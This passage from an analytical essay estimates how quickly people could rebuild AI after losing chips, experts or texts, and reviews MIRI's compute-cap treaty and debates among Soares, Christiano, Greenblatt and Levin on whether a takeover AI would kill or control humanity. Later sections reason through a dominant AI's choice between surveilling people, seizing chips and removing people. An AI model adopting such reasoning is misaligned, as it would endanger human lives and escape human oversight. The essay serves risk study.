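China's effort to build EUV machines shows how long this know-how takes to acquire, even with money and experienced people. An EUV machine produces light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. The machines cost around $250 million each, and ASML's most advanced models weigh 180 tons. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't produce commercial chips with the technology until 2019.

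Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that finished a prototype machine in early 2025 as part of a six-year government programme involving thousands of engineers. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

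The team consisted of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Two people with knowledge of the project said it would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The team also had parts from older ASML machines to take apart, but it struggled to match the mirrors and other optics that ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

The laboratory also tries to record practical skills. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera at each desk films the work, and anyone who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus. The films might preserve movements that no manual would mention, though a graduate would still have to practise them.

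Later reports have been less encouraging for China. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source, which it said was made of 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to solve. Its output is 15 watts, while commercial machines use several hundred, and the light source is only one component of an EUV machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions.

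China has made more progress with the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) technology, which prints coarser circuits. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use.

We can't tell from this record exactly how long the world would need to regain EUV. China had to work around export controls, which people rebuilding with everyone's cooperation would not face. But it could also recruit ASML's staff and buy old machines, and after a collapse the machines might be gone and the staff might be old.

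### Rebuilding from three starting points

If people stopped building AI and later wanted to train a model with as much computation as Grok 4, they would need anywhere from months to decades. This assumes that the papers and code survive, that a few thousand people with experience are free to work, and that the rest of the economy is normal.

If today's chips and data centres remained, chips would hardly limit rebuilding. In December 2025, Lee estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle do a run the size of Grok 4's in ten days.

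People would mainly need time to put a team together, repair the software, collect data and do small experiments. They could do much of this in parallel, but the main training run would have to wait for the experiments, and post-training would have to wait for the main run. Rebuilding would probably take about six months to two years, since skilled companies have usually caught up with each other within that time. But the chips would not stay useful forever. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips typically last only a few years, although this is partly because owners replace them with better ones.

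If only consumer devices remained, people would quickly rebuild small models. A good gaming graphics card does perhaps 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, a tenth as many as an H100. With nanochat's methods, one card could train a model like GPT-2 in about a week.

Larger models would be much harder to train, because they don't fit in one card's memory and the cards would have to exchange data over home internet connections. Scher and colleagues write that 2025 training methods need such fast links that chips with slow connections can effectively only run models, not train them, so people would have to develop better methods first. If they did, and the slow links wasted 90% of each card's time, ten thousand cards could do a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about three years, and a million cards could do one the size of Grok 4's in four. Including the time to develop the software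 and recruit the cards' owners, five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for the larger model, but it could take much longer if nobody could get a million owners to cooperate.

If people had to rebuild the chip factories too, the steps that have to be done in sequence would determine how long it took. The times below are rough guesses, informed by ASML's history and the Chinese programme. They assume that no working EUV machine survives, but that knowledge of EUV does, on paper and in some people's heads.

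| Step | Years | What it must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Build EUV machines, including the optics | 6–12 | Nothing |
| Put up the factory buildings | 2–4 | Nothing |
| Build a data centre and its power supply | 2–3 | Nothing |
| Train engineers and collect data | 2–5 | Nothing |
| Raise the yield | 2–4 | Machines and buildings |
| Make enough chips | 1 | A good yield |
| Train the model | 0.5–1 | Chips and data centre |

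Rebuilding would take about 16 to 30 years if people did one step at a time, and about 10 to 18 if they overlapped every step they could. They could finish the buildings, the data centre and the training of engineers while still working on the machines. Hiring more builders therefore wouldn't shorten the overlapped schedule, but a better way to make the machines' mirrors would.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure if governments had decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain. They don't show how they arrived at this, but it fits the lower end of the range.

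People could rebuild sooner if they accepted worse chips. If DUV machines survived, rebuilders could skip the longest step and might need only five to ten years, though they would have to make many more chips and use more electricity. Huawei already relies on older machines. If the DUV machines were also lost, along with the factories that supply pure chemicals and silicon, rebuilding might take more than 18 years.

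### How better algorithms reduce the need for chips

All these calculations assume a fixed amount of computation, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. Epoch AI's earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

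In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and warns that the evidence is poor because companies often don't disclose their training computation and a few noisy data points can produce absurd rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a higher estimate by combining Epoch AI's computation estimates with scores on a general index. This estimate measures how much computation later models need to reach a level that another model had already reached.

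If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a training run that needs C operations today will need C ÷ gᵗ after t years. Sixteen H100s running for a year can do about 2 × 10²³ operations. The table shows how long it would take for that to be enough to match a model like Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| None, because nobody does research | Never |
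| 2-fold (Ho's low figure) | 11 |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 7.5 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 3.4 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.9 |

Stopping people from getting chips would therefore work much better if it also stopped research. If knowledge stayed where it is today, a chip shortage would limit people as much in 2046 as it would now, but if knowledge kept growing, a small group might need only a few years to rebuild AI.

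But the higher rates probably overstate what people could do without large computers. Ho argues that much of the gain comes from a few methods that, like the transformer, save more computation in larger training runs. In one study Ho discusses, replacing an older network design with a transformer cut the computation needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers who could train only small models would gain less from such methods.

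Distillation and better data also account for a lot of the progress. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train, though BERT had to be trained first.

Karpathy's nanochat trains on eight H100s for two hours, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 40 times fewer than GPT-2 needed seven years earlier. That is an improvement of only about 1.7-fold a year. This compares one hobby-sized project with one old model, but it suggests that people who had only small machines would be unlikely to improve efficiency tenfold a year.

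Even slow progress in reducing the computation needed for training would matter over a long rebuild. If that computation halved every year during the ten years it took to rebuild chip factories, people would need a thousandth as many chips at the end. They could train something like Grok 4 in 100 days on about 145 H100s instead of 145,000. A factory with a terrible yield could still produce a few hundred chips, so people may be able to rebuild AI before they finish rebuilding the factories.

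### Human proposals to control chips

Several people who want governments to halt AI development accept that the knowledge is already widespread, so they propose controlling chips, much as governments control fissile material. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, with a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a more detailed agreement in 2025.

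The agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition of countries. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in 18 days but would need five years to perform 10²⁴, so a small group with a legal number of chips could train small models without supervision but could not easily break the ban.

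The coalition's inspectors would track chips from the factory to the data centre, and intelligence agencies would look for chips that already exist. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but the leading governments would have to agree to each sale of chipmaking equipment, because a country that built its own supply chain and then withdrew from the agreement could make chips for many years. The leading governments could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year, to prevent stockpiling.

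Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* objects that chips are far easier to distribute and hide than the materials for a nuclear weapon. A smuggler could carry several chips in a suitcase, but a frontier training run needs about a hundred thousand, and as much electricity as a small city. The objection is strongest against a ban that has to last for decades, because the number of chips needed to build a given AI system would fall every year that research continued.

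This is why the agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but give three reasons a limit on chips alone would fail. First, they use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and so would need no approval. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible. Second, progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might invent a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

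The banned research would include better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered machines, and improvements in AI chips and how they are made. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people work at the frontier, and cite a programme that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after 1994.

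The agreement tries to stop new methods from becoming known, rather than make people forget the ones they already know. This is easier, but it still requires governments to supervise a great deal of ordinary science. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice secret projects that use many chips and researchers, but are less confident that the agencies would notice a handful of people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers.

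They also considered destroying the chips and shutting down the factories, which would give other countries far longer to react if one broke the agreement. They decided against it because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough.

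## Whether people would have to be removed or controlled

MIRI's proposed agreement would control chips and research without trying to erase the knowledge of how to build AI. A dominant AI could do the same, so the argument about rivals needs a further reason why the AI would have to remove people or control their lives. That reason may depend on what people could rebuild if they lost some of what they need to build AI and kept the rest.

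### Popper's libraries

In his 1972 book *Objective Knowledge*, the philosopher Karl Popper imagined two disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they have learned about making and using them, but libraries and the ability to learn from books survive. Popper thought that civilisation could get going again after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and he expected that civilisation would not return for thousands of years.

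Popper was trying to show that knowledge exists independently of physical objects and what goes on in people's minds. Both of his imagined disasters destroy the same machines and skills, but only one destroys the books, so the books must explain the difference in outcomes.

Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge suggests an objection. Popper's survivors who still have libraries also have "the ability to learn from books", which includes many unwritten skills. They can read, follow a diagram, do algebra and notice when a calculation has gone wrong. Without those skills, the books would be as useless to them as tablets in Linear A, an ancient Cretan script that nobody today can read. So they are more like educated people who have forgotten their trade than people who know nothing.

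Popper asked whether civilisation would recover at all. How soon people could build a rival matters much more to a dominant AI, and Popper's phrase "after much suffering" could mean ten years or five hundred.

### Four ways to lose part of the capacity

In each case below, the rest of the economy works normally. The times are rough guesses at how long it would take to build a model like today's best.

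Suppose everyone who has trained a model were gone, but the papers, code, open-weight models and chips remained. Millions of programmers, engineers and physicists could still read the papers, and any of them could run Karpathy's nanochat in a day. To build a frontier model, they would have to learn what the lost experts knew from practice, mostly by working up from small models with help from open-weight ones. A doctorate takes two to six years with a supervisor, so five to ten years seems reasonable for a generation learning these skills without teachers. The loss of unwritten skill would add several years but probably wouldn't stop them. Recovery would be harder if the chipmakers were gone too, because chip yields would collapse and people would have to rely mostly on existing chips.

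Suppose the texts and models are gone but the experts and chips remain. The experts would write down what they remembered, as the British scientists from Los Alamos did for the bomb. This would be easier for machine learning than it was for the bomb, since thousands of people could write a small training program from memory. Rewriting the large software libraries would take teams many months, and so would collecting new training data. Nobody remembers the layout of a chip with tens of billions of transistors, but the existing chips would keep working while designers drew new ones. Rebuilding might take one to three years. It would help that the experts still had their tacit knowledge, which is the hardest part to write down, but they would have to pass it on before they retired.

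If the chips and chip factories were gone but the texts and experts remained, rebuilding would take about 10 to 18 years. Unwritten skill matters most in this case because chipmaking involves so much of it and people who train models couldn't practise without computers.

In the last case people keep everything, but someone monitors them and stops any attempt to train a powerful model. If the monitoring ended after a few months, experienced teams could probably return to the frontier within six months to two years. After two generations of it, nobody alive would have trained a large model, and the world would be in the same position as if the experts had disappeared and left their papers behind. Monitoring for that long would therefore produce the kind of uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi described.

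| What people lose | What they keep | Time to rebuild | Effect of unwritten skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Texts and chips | 5–10 years | Adds several years |
| Texts and models | Experts and chips | 1–3 years | Speeds up the work while the experts are alive |
| Chips and factories | Texts and experts | 10–18 years | Adds years, mostly in chipmaking |
| Freedom to act | Everything else | 6 months to 2 years after a short watch | Adds years after a long watch |

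People could eventually rebuild AI in all four cases, as the argument about rivals assumes. But losing the chips and factories would delay them longest, even though everyone would keep their knowledge. An AI that wanted to delay rivals as long as possible would do better to take the chips than to destroy the books or remove the experts.

### Why Soares thinks removal would be easier

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares removing people with two alternatives. The AI could build everything it owns to withstand whatever superintelligence people made next. Or, as he discusses in a footnote, it could monitor people, but it would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a rival while they tried to get around the monitoring. Soares thinks removal sounds much easier than monitoring.

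The best point in favour of this reasoning is that the watcher has to succeed every time, since the builders need to succeed only once. A watch with a 0.1% chance of failing in any one year has about a 10% chance of failing at some point in a century, and a 63% chance over a thousand years. Removing people would happen once and leave nobody to watch. Permanent knowledge matters here because the watch could end if people could forget for good how to build AI.

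However, these figures hold only if the watcher never improves. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of it ever failing is only about 2%. A dominant AI would probably get better at watching, while people whose research it had stopped would not get better at evading it. Missing an attempt also wouldn't mean defeat, because the builders would still have to train their model and catch up with an AI that controlled nearly everything else.

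The comparison also leaves out the risks of removing people. People who might have accepted a ban on one kind of engineering would fight for their lives, so an AI that was not yet sure of winning would be taking a large risk to avoid a smaller one.

Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and Soares added an opening line to make this clear after some commenters objected. Soares agreed that the post alone doesn't establish that everyone will die, because that also requires showing that a real AI wouldn't care. Soares also accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if one actually expected people to live on, confined to the solar system and held forever at a low level of technology. That closely matches the controlled outcome, but Soares gave it a low probability.

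### Rivals and resources in the 2025 book

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, make their full case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rivals seem to be a minor part of it. *Book Review*, a condensed account, first lists the reasons a superintelligence would not keep people around: they wouldn't be useful, needed, the best trading partners or the best pets, and it would do better by not leaving them alone. The review only then adds that people might set off nuclear weapons or build another superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the danger through indifference. Most people have nothing against orangutans, but they clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land.

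The book's online supplement concentrates on the same points. The two central ones in *Resources for Chapter 5* are that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a little, and neither concerns what people know.

The supplement also argues that an AI would not spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* calculates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, which is almost nothing to an AI that can harvest stars. But people could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, and hardly anyone does, because they have no reason to. Similarly, Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to make a special effort to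 leave a gap for that light.

Trade may not give the AI enough reason to spare people, though some people hope it would. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that this doesn't guarantee that people could produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce itself with the same sunlight. Similarly, when Europeans reached the Americas, trading with the people there was not necessarily worth more to them than taking the land.

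These are good replies to anyone who thinks an AI would spare people just because keeping them alive takes few resources. But they also make the argument about rivals mostly unnecessary. An AI that wouldn't spare the sunlight would kill people even if none of them knew how to build AI. An AI that did spare it would already be giving up far more energy than it would need to guard them. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. Even if that estimate is far too low, and guarding people takes ten times as much energy as all human bodies use, the total would be 8 trillion watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 174,000 trillion watts, more than 20,000 times as much.

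That comparison applies to an AI that already operates on the scale of the solar system. The world's power stations today produce an average of roughly 3.5 trillion watts, less than half of what that surveillance would use. An AI in its first years of power couldn't watch everyone so closely, and that is when the concern about rivals is most serious.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied to Soares in the comments. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%. He also said Soares had done a bad job of explaining why it is closer to 50% than to 1%.

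Christiano objected that killing everyone might gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it would eventually control. Keeping Earth livable would slow its expansion, but more likely by a month than by a year. He also estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

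If we take those figures at face value, we can work out how much an AI would have to value people in order to keep them. The expected cost of keeping them safely under control, as a share of everything the AI has, is

cost of the watch + chance of failure × loss if it fails

With Christiano's figures, if a failure of control would lose the AI all its resources, the total is 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁹ × 1, or about one billionth. If a failure would lose it only a thousandth of its resources, the total is about two trillionths. An AI that valued human survival at more than this total would choose control over removal. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

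Christiano gave no calculation for the two figures about the danger from people, and the one-in-a-billion chance of failure is the more doubtful. The other figure, eight trillion watts to keep watch over people, looks plausible for a very advanced AI and is about two hundredths of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

Because an AI would gain so little by taking people's resources, Christiano concluded that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than that gain. The main question was therefore whether an AI would care even a little, which Soares did not address in his post. Christiano thought that minds usually have messy preferences, and that there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. An AI might also have strategic reasons to be kind. For example, a surviving civilisation elsewhere could run simulations of AIs that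 wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat their creators well. Soares and Yudkowsky reject this kind of reasoning, and Soares said that one version of it had always looked like "mumbojumbo".

Christiano thought three other causes of mass death were more likely than an indifferent AI that killed people for their resources:

1. Several powerful AIs might fight each other. Growing a few days faster doesn't gain much for the AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them wins, so each might take what people need to live. Christiano considered this the most likely cause.
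2. A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over. It might have to carry out threats, or find it hard to be sure that people were no danger to it while they were alive.
3. An AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting Earth in particular to become a data centre, or being too impatient to accept any delay.

Christiano keeps Soares's worry about rivals in the second item on this list, but limits it to weak AIs. Soares replied that drawn-out fights over resources seemed unlikely, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. If so, the period in which an AI is too weak to be safe from rivals would also be short.

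### Estimates from Greenblatt and Levin

Ryan Greenblatt considers the same question in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems from doing harm. If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt would expect about 50% of the people now alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%. Greenblatt attributes the totals to three causes, but calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

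The largest risk is industrial expansion, which would make Earth unlivable unless the AIs chose to prevent it. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). After some adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

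AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that they might as well be dead. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that this kills many people and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

The argument about rivals falls under the remaining cause, that killing people might help an AI take or keep power. If people survive the industrial expansion, Greenblatt expects this cause to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Since the chance of surviving the expansion is 85%, this cause adds about four percentage points to the total extinction risk of 25%. Those four points also include killing during the takeover itself, so fear of future rivals accounts for less than a fifth of the extinction risk in these estimates.

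Greenblatt argues that a tiny motive to keep people alive could save them from an AI's industrial expansion, because sparing them would take almost none of its resources. That motive probably wouldn't be enough if killing them made a real difference to the AI's hold on power. Only a strong motive would save them then, and Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that an AI would value human survival at more than a thousandth of its resources. However, killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them.

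These numbers depend heavily on the chance that an AI cares. A reader who accepted most of the reasoning put that chance at 10% to 15% at most. With that estimate, Greenblatt's figures would give a much higher risk of extinction, but nearly all of the increase would come from industrial expansion.

The researcher John Clark Levin also objects that Greenblatt expects too many outcomes with intermediate death tolls. Levin thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. People would resist an AI that was boiling their oceans, and either they would defeat it before it had a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Societies also tend to withstand pressure until their defences fail, and then deaths rise very quickly, as they would in an epidemic once the hospitals were overwhelmed. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most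 kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of its actions as carefully as the one Greenblatt describes. When today's models defy people, their behavior has often looked more like delusion or deliberate malice than planning, and a future AI might kill people even if doing so harmed its own interests and put it at risk.

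Levin's estimates for all futures, including those with no takeover, are a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these, Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. We get the same figure if we count only the first two outcomes as takeovers and assume that the middle one kills about half of humanity:

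(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) ÷ 0.37 = 89%

So the 89% probably leaves out any takeover that kills almost nobody, including one followed by permanent control, which is the alternative to removal. Levin's argument against permanent control is that people would resist it. But resistance would give an AI a reason to fight people even if nobody remembered how to train a model.

### What permanent knowledge supports

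The argument's conclusion, that lasting prevention requires removing people or controlling them, covers measures that differ enormously in how much they demand.

| What the AI does | What has to be true, besides the knowledge being permanent | What it has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Watches chips | A rival needs many specialised chips | Factories, data centres and stockpiles |
| Watches specialists | The skill is scarce and slow to learn | Between a few thousand and about 500,000 people |
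| Watches everyone | Anyone can learn the skill from texts and use it on ordinary computers | 8 billion people |
| Removes people | No watch is good enough, and the AI doesn't value people enough to accept the risk | Nobody |

Every position in the table assumes that nobody can erase the knowledge, so the permanence of that knowledge doesn't show which position is right. It means only that, as with nuclear weapons, prevention has to continue for as long as people exist and has to control something other than knowledge.

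Building AI requires knowledge, skill, chips and electricity together, so blocking any one of them is enough to prevent it. Blocking two is more reliable. If one attempt in a hundred would evade the monitoring of chips and one in ten would evade the monitoring of specialists, only one in a thousand would evade both, assuming the two kinds of monitoring fail independently.

While few people have the skill to build AI, the AI could concentrate on removing or controlling the roughly half a million people who publish research on it, about one person in 16,000. The group it would need to target would grow as open-weight models improved and newcomers needed less help from experts.

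Continued research would also make monitoring harder, because people could train a dangerous model with fewer and fewer chips. Like the governments in MIRI's proposed agreement, the AI would have to restrict research as well as chips. Researchers can think of a new method in private, but they usually have to tell colleagues about it or test it on many chips before it becomes useful, and both are harder to hide. The AI would therefore have reason to watch specialists, but it would have reason to watch everyone only if ordinary computers became sufficient to train a dangerous model.

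MIRI writes that an AI is liable to treat anything that could interfere with its goal as a threat. *A critique of MIRI’s The Problem* objects that this assumes elimination is the only response to a threat. People also develop vaccines, build fences and sign treaties, and a superintelligence could find subtler solutions, such as limiting a few specific human capabilities. Not all of these examples support the objection, since people eradicated smallpox once they could. But the critique is right that calling something a threat doesn't settle what to do about it.

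*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes what the milder outcome might look like. Once AIs had an overwhelming advantage, they could easily guard against any danger from people, so people might live comfortably but never have more than a tiny share of the universe's resources. This depends on the AIs caring slightly about humanity, roughly as much as we might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could safely leave alone.

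Removing people wouldn't end the danger from rivals either. Other AIs might already exist, and a dominant AI that builds successors or sends copies of itself to distant stars risks some of them developing different goals. It would need to guard chips and factories against other machines, and could use much of the same system against people. That weakens the comparison in Soares's footnote, which treats all the resources needed for monitoring as a consequence of letting people live.

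### When the fear of rivals could decide the matter

A rival built by people could threaten a dominant AI only until that AI was too far ahead. Suppose the AI reaches that point *s* years after the takeover, and people need *b* years to build a rival. A dangerous rival could then appear during a window of *s* − *b* years, or never if *s* − *b* is zero or less. The rebuild times below are rough estimates based on today's technology.

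| What people have left | Rebuild time | AI is secure after 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 1 year | 1 year of danger | 9 years | 29 years |
| Only consumer devices | 8 years | None | 2 years | 22 years |
| No chips or factories | 15 years | None | None | 15 years |

An AI that controlled the chips and expected to be secure within ten years would have little reason to fear what people knew. Someone who thinks a late and much weaker rival could still do serious damage, or bargain by threatening to, would pick a larger value of *s*. Soares, who thinks an AI would do better to "nip that problem in the bud", seems to lean this way.

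An AI that relies on people to run its power stations and chip factories would lose both if it removed those people, so it could remove them only once machines could do that work. The fear of rivals is therefore a reason for removal only after the AI can do without people and before it is secure from anything they could build. That period might last for decades, or it might not exist, if the AI became secure while it still needed human workers.

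During that period, an AI that didn't care about people would either watch them or remove them, whichever took fewer resources and carried less risk. Greenblatt's point about small motives suggests that an AI that cared only slightly might make the same choice, because its survival would be at stake. Once it was secure, a slight preference for keeping people would be enough for it to watch them rather than remove them, since watching them would take almost none of its resources.

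The people now alive would be safe only if the AI valued them in particular, not just the survival of the species. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve the species and leave the AI with no human rivals in the meantime.
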